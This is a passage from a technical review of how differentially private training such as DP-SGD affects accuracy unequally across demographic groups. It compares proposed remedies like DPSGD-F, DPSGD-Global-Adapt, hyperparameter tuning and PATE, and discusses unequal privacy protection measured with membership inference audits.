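The cosine falls as the batch average turns away from a group, so the left side is large when clipping turns the step away from a group with long gradients. In the ten-person example, the left side is 5.7 and the right side is 0.5, so this test detects the harm that the 2021 condition missed.

Esipova and colleagues then compared the bounds on the Adult data. Clipping hurt one group more than the other, but the 2021 lower bound on the difference was negative at every iteration they checked. That bound was correct, since the true difference was larger, but a negative lower bound can't be used to detect a disparity. Their own bound stayed close to the true difference in harm from direction errors. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 2021 bound covers all the harm from clipping, while theirs covers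 only the harm from direction errors. The network also violated the convexity assumption behind both bounds, so the theory doesn't guarantee the close fit they observed on this one dataset.

They also argue that noise matters less than errors in gradient direction, because noise has no preferred direction and its errors tend to cancel. In their experiments, training methods that kept the gradients aligned had larger noise terms than DP-SGD but produced smaller disparities, which is good evidence for their ranking. But noise cancels only in the slope term of the Taylor expansion, not in the curvature term. In the 2019 digit experiment, clipping alone did far less damage to the 8s than clipping with noise, so direction errors can't explain all of the damage.

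### Which causes are necessary?

Yao and Juarez reviewed 20 studies and sorted the proposed causes into four layers: the privacy method, the learning algorithm and its settings, the training dataset, and the underlying population. They then assessed whether each factor is necessary (the disparity can't occur without it) or sufficient (it guarantees the disparity). Their conclusions about the factors in the 2021 paper are as follows.

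| Factor | Role in the 2021 paper | Verdict of Yao and Juarez |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A main cause | Necessary |
| Clipping | A main cause | Not necessary |
| Distance to the decision boundary | Affects harm from noise | Likely necessary |
| Input length | Affects harm from clipping and noise | Unsettled |
| Relative group size | Minor | Not necessary |

Whether input length is a necessary factor is unsettled. In their table they call the evidence inconclusive, but in the text they class the factor as not necessary, mainly for lack of support. They consider a small dataset likely to be necessary, because a larger one needs less noise for the same privacy. The 2021 formula for output perturbation is consistent with this, since doubling the number of records cuts the excessive risk to about a quarter. They conclude that no single factor is sufficient, and that the only combination that may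 be sufficient is a small dataset with unequal distances to the decision boundary.

Yao and Juarez conclude that clipping is not necessary for disparate impact, because private methods without it can also produce disparities. Clipping may still cause most of the disparity in DP-SGD. Noise is necessary almost by definition, because these methods get their privacy from it.

Because both factors are likely necessary, Yao and Juarez infer that together they are sufficient. That doesn't follow, because an effect can require both factors and still need a third. It is also doubtful that unequal distances are necessary. In the analysis by Mangold and colleagues, two groups with equal margins can still face different risks if one has longer inputs.

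It is also unclear what counts as a small dataset. Yao and Juarez cite a medical imaging study by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, in which private training on nearly 200,000 images caused no significant disparity. Esipova and colleagues trained on about 160,000 celebrity photographs at ε = 2.49, and accuracy fell by 15.7 points for people wearing glasses and 9.3 for everyone else. More data reduces the noise needed for a given ε, but it doesn't correct the direction errors that a fixed clipping bound causes.

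## Attempts to reduce the disparity and how they performed

Tran and colleagues tried to remove the causes they had identified. Their remedy adds two penalties to the training loss, one for unequal harm from clipping and one for unequal Hessian traces:

L(θ; D) + Σ_a ( γ₁ · |⟨g_a − g_D, g_D − ḡ_D⟩| + γ₂ · |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)| )

The sum runs over the groups, H is the Hessian for the whole population, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The clipping penalty compares how much clipping reduces a group's progress with how much it reduces the population's. In the ten-person example, it is 8.1 for the minority and 0.9 for the majority, and it would be zero for both if clipping reduced their progress equally.

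Computing Hessian traces at every step is slow, so Tran and colleagues replaced each group's trace with the group's average of 1 − Σf_k², the uncertainty factor from their analysis of noise. This average needs only the model's predictions, but it leaves out input length. The penalty is therefore zero for two equally uncertain groups even if one has much longer inputs and so a larger trace.

With both weights set to 1, the remedy reduced unfairness in 6 of the 8 cases Tran and colleagues studied, and it made the private models more useful. Smaller weights sometimes failed to reduce the disparity, and large ones could make it worse. Tran and colleagues had no method for choosing the weights. They suggested adapting the automatic multipliers from Fioretto's 2020 paper, though this would add to the privacy loss. They acknowledged that the penalties slow down training.

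The remedy also has a privacy problem, which they don't discuss. DP-SGD's guarantee requires that no record can change the sum of the clipped gradients by more than C. Esipova and colleagues wrote out the remedy's algorithm from the code that Tran and colleagues released. The algorithm computes both penalties from averages over the whole batch, without noise, and adds them to every example's loss before clipping each example's gradient. One person's record can therefore change every other example's gradient. In a batch of 256, clipping alone limits the change in the sum to 511C, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change of C. The real leakage may be far below this worst case, but the usual calculation of ε doesn't cover the remedy as coded.

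The code also seems to contain a different second penalty from the paper's. In the transcription, it is

½ · ( f_a(1 − f_a) + f_b(1 − f_b) )

where f_a and f_b are the model's average predictions for the two groups. This adds the groups' terms together instead of comparing them. It is smallest when the model confidently gives everybody in a group the same answer. A perfect classifier that says yes to half of each group and no to the other half would get the largest possible penalty. If the transcription is right, tests of the code are not quite tests of the remedy in the paper.

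### A separate clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues had already proposed a more direct repair in 2020. Their method, DPSGD-F, gives a group a higher clipping bound if more of its gradients are too long. At each step it counts how many of group k's gradients exceed a base bound C₀ and sets

C_k = C₀ · (1 + share of group k's gradients above C₀ / share of all gradients above C₀)

Suppose C₀ is 1 and a minority makes up a tenth of the batch. If 80% of the minority's gradients and 20% of the majority's exceed C₀, then 26% of all gradients in the batch exceed it. The minority's bound is then about 4.1 and the majority's about 1.8. The counts are private too, but one person can change them by only 1, so the method can add a lot of noise to them and use very little of the privacy budget (about 0.01 of ε in the experiments).

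DPSGD-F nearly closed the gaps in tests by Xu and colleagues. When 8s were rare, accuracy on them fell by 4.3 points instead of 68.1, and accuracy on 2s fell by 2.8 instead of 7.1. In the Dutch data with fewer women, the accuracy loss shrank from 24.0 points to 4.4 for women and from 8.6 to 2.8 for men.

They also tried giving more weight to smaller groups. On the digits, this equalised the losses at 15.1 points each, which doubled the loss for the 2s. On the Adult data it changed nothing, as one would expect if group size wasn't the cause of the disparity there.

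Raising the clipping bound C for all examples removes much of the disparity. When Xu and colleagues raised C from 1 to 5 in ordinary DP-SGD, at the same ε, the rare 8s lost 11.0 points instead of 68.1. The 2s lost only about 1.5, so a gap remained, but most of the 8s' original loss came from a bound that was too low for this task.

DPSGD-F may have been less private in practice than its guarantee states. The published algorithm adds noise proportional to the largest group's bound, as the guarantee requires. The version that Esipova and colleagues print, which they took from the released code and used in their own tests, adds noise proportional to C₀. At least one group's gradients exceed C₀ at or above the average rate, so the largest bound is at least 2C₀, apart from noise in the counts. The noise would then be at most half as large as it should be. Esipova and colleagues' description in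 words matches the published algorithm, so the printed version may be a slip. If it isn't, DPSGD-F's accuracy figures are too high for the stated level of privacy.

### Scaling all the gradients together

DPSGD-F and the 2021 remedy both require a group label for every training example. A lender may not be allowed to collect that information, and holding it creates another privacy risk. Esipova and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't require group labels. Since they attribute the disparity to gradient misalignment, they wanted to shrink gradients without changing the direction of their average.

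They started from DPSGD-Global, which Zhiqi Bu and colleagues designed in 2021 to make private training converge better. It multiplies every gradient by the same factor, C₀/Z, where Z is meant to exceed the length of the longest gradient. In the ten-person example, with C₀ = 1 and Z = 10, the minority's gradient shrinks from (10, 0) to (1, 0) and each majority gradient from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1). The average becomes (0.1, 0.09), which points the same way as the original (1, 0.9) but is a tenth as long. Raising the learning rate tenfold restores the length of the step but makes the noise term in the 2021 formula a hundred times as large, because that term grows with the square of the learning rate.

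DPSGD-Global discards any gradient longer than Z, which is likely to hurt the groups that need help. Esipova and colleagues' version, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, clips those gradients to length C₀ instead. It also adjusts Z during training, using a noisy count of the gradients above a threshold set to Z or 0.7Z.

The alignment is imperfect because some of the longest gradients still get clipped. With the settings they used, Z shrinks when fewer than about 10% of the gradients exceed the threshold and grows when more do, so the share above the threshold should settle near 10%. If a group makes up 1% of the data, all of its gradients could be among those clipped.

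### How the remedies compared

Esipova and colleagues tested the methods on two census datasets, a set of digits with few 8s, and celebrity faces, with ε between 2.27 and 5.90. The table shows the gap in privacy cost, which is the difference between two groups' losses in accuracy, in percentage points. The groups are men and women, 2s and 8s, and people with and without glasses.

| Method | Adult | Dutch | Digits | Faces |
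|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 6.9 | 3.4 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| 2021 remedy | 7.9 | 1.4 | not tested | not tested |
| DPSGD-F | 0.2 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| DPSGD-Global | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 0.0 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 |

The 2021 remedy performed worst of the remedies, and its code could not handle the image tasks. On the Adult data it widened the accuracy gap between men and women but cut the gap in excessive risk from 0.17 to 0.05. Men's excessive risk fell from 0.39 to 0.18, while women's rose slightly. The remedy lowered the loss from the model's errors without making more of its predictions correct. The model classified 68.8% of men and 88.5% of women correctly, roughly what it would score by predicting a low income for everybody.

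On the Dutch data the pattern was reversed. The accuracy gap shrank from 3.4 points to 1.4, but the gap in excessive risk grew from 0.018 to 0.026, and both groups' losses rose. The remedy was designed to equalise excessive risk, but it narrowed that gap only on the other dataset, where it did not narrow the accuracy gap, which matters more to the people being classified.

On the Adult data, the private model trained with DPSGD-Global-Adapt correctly classified 80.7% of men and 92.3% of women, slightly better than the ordinary model's 80.5% and 92.2%. Poor settings for the other models are a more likely explanation than privacy with no loss of accuracy. The models trained with DP-SGD and the 2021 remedy had learned almost nothing beyond the most common answer. Esipova and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for the baselines on this dataset and 0.2 for their own method. Global scaling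 does call for a higher rate, but they don't report searching for the best settings for DP-SGD.

### Is tuning enough?

Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that good settings can remove the disparity without any special method. Earlier studies had mostly reused settings that worked for the ordinary model when training the private one. When de Oliveira and colleagues tuned the private model separately, they found that it didn't necessarily treat groups less equally than the ordinary model did. However, they measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, rather than by accuracy.

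Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested the claim on six datasets at ε = 5. On the smaller datasets they tried 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training time, activation function, optimiser and clipping bound. They first trained the private model with the ordinary model's best settings, tuning only the clipping bound. With these settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four datasets: Adult, Compas (which concerns re-arrest), faces and digits.

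Full tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets. It eliminated the extra accuracy gap on Compas and reduced it on Adult, but didn't significantly reduce it on the face or digit data. Tuning is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't reliably remove the disparity. Settings that made the private model more accurate generally also narrowed its gaps, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy usually improves fairness somewhat too.

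Whether private training appears to widen the gap between groups can depend on the measure. On Adult, private training with the reused settings widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap. On an employment dataset, where the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing, it widened the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap. This explains only part of the disagreement with de Oliveira and colleagues. Demelius and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 results and found that tuning had helped on one income dataset but had not reduced the AUC disparity on Adult.

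They then tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt in the same way. With reused settings, it significantly reduced the accuracy gap on Adult and the faces compared with DP-SGD. When both methods were tuned, the advantage on Adult disappeared, which supports the suspicion that the original baseline's settings were poorly chosen. It kept its advantage on the faces and gained one on the digits. On the other three datasets, it made no significant difference to the accuracy gap, tuned or not. It rarely did harm, so it is still reasonable to try, especially on images. Each comparison used five training runs per method and may have missed small effects.

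Tuning also weakens privacy, because every trial run uses the private data and the stated ε covers only one run. Methods for private tuning exist, but Demelius and colleagues did not use them. They cite evidence that the leak is small in realistic attacks, but this evidence doesn't guarantee privacy.

A developer can also start from a pretrained model. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Leonard Berrada and colleagues (2023) privately fine-tuned large pretrained image models. Their classifiers came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets, and on the two medical datasets, disparities between demographic groups were no larger than with non-private models. This fits the theory, because a pretrained model already has useful features and so has less to learn from the few private examples of a rare group.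 The benefit presumably depends on the pretraining data representing that group reasonably well, and the privacy guarantee doesn't protect the people in that data.

### Fioretto's later routes

Fioretto and Cuong Tran also studied PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which trains models privately without clipping gradients. A developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the labels of public examples, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Each person's record is used to train only one teacher, so it can affect only that teacher's votes.

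In *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023), Tran and Fioretto showed that PATE also reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. The noise added to the teachers' votes is more likely to change the result when the vote is close. Suppose 100 teachers choose between two labels and each count gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise reverses a vote of 51 to 49 about 44% of the time and a vote of 60 to 40 about 8% of the time, but almost never a vote of 90 to 10. A group whose members tend to lie near the decision boundary therefore gets more wrong labels. Tran and Fioretto proposed giving the student the noisy vote shares instead of only the winner, so that a near-tie doesn't turn into a confident label.

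*FairDP* (2025), by Khang Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, trains a separate model for each group, adds noise to each group's gradients, and repeatedly merges the group models into one. Each group has equal influence on the merged model, however small the group is. Because the distribution of the noise is known, the method can also put a statistical bound on how unfair the final model's decisions can be.

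FairDP's certificate concerns the differences between groups in the finished model, whereas the 2021 paper measured only the differences that privacy adds. FairDP needs group labels. The same amount of noise also distorts a small group's average gradient more, because the average is taken over fewer examples.

### When the protection itself is unequal

Methods that reduce the accuracy disparity can make privacy protection unequal, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge about DPSGD-F. All groups receive the same noise, but a group with a lower clipping bound has less influence on the model, so the noise protects it more. By their reasoning, if the bound is 4.1 for the minority and 1.8 for the majority, the majority's effective ε is about 43% of the minority's. Everyone still gets at least the stated privacy guarantee, but the group that gains accuracy has less protection beyond it.

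In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured such differences with membership inference attacks, which use a model's loss on a record to guess whether the record was in its training data. They define a record's risk as twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores zero. A group's risk is the average over its members, and the disparity is the gap in risk between the most and least exposed groups.

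The most rigorous version of this audit trains many models with and without each record in turn, which takes far too long. Yang and colleagues instead left out a random selection of records each time, so they could use every model to audit all the records. They chose a separate attack threshold for each record after seeing the results, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, though this should affect all groups to a similar degree.

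For a digit classifier, the disparity fell from 4.9 percentage points with ordinary training to 3.5 with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The same ε sets the same upper bound on everyone's risk, but the actual risk can be further below that bound for some groups than for others.

Yang and colleagues found that groups contributing more to the gradient were easier to attack, so their method lowers those groups' clipping bounds. This is roughly the reverse of DPSGD-F, which raises the bound for groups with long gradients. The two methods measure a group's gradients differently and won't always disagree, but if a group's gradients are long and point the same way, DPSGD-F would raise its bound and the new method would lower it. On the digits, the new method reduced the disparity in risk to 2.9 points, and overall accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.6%. Yang and colleagues report that it neither worsened nor repaired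 unfairness in the model's predictions.

Other fairness repairs affect privacy less predictably. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, examined five common ones, including reweighting the training examples, adding fairness constraints during training and adjusting the predictions afterwards. They ran membership inference attacks separately on subgroups defined by both a sensitive attribute and the true label. Whether the risk from these attacks rose depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the repair. Adding differential privacy reliably reduced the risk, but it also lowered accuracy for some subgroups, often the underrepresented ones, to nearly the level of random guessing, while others kept acceptable accuracy.
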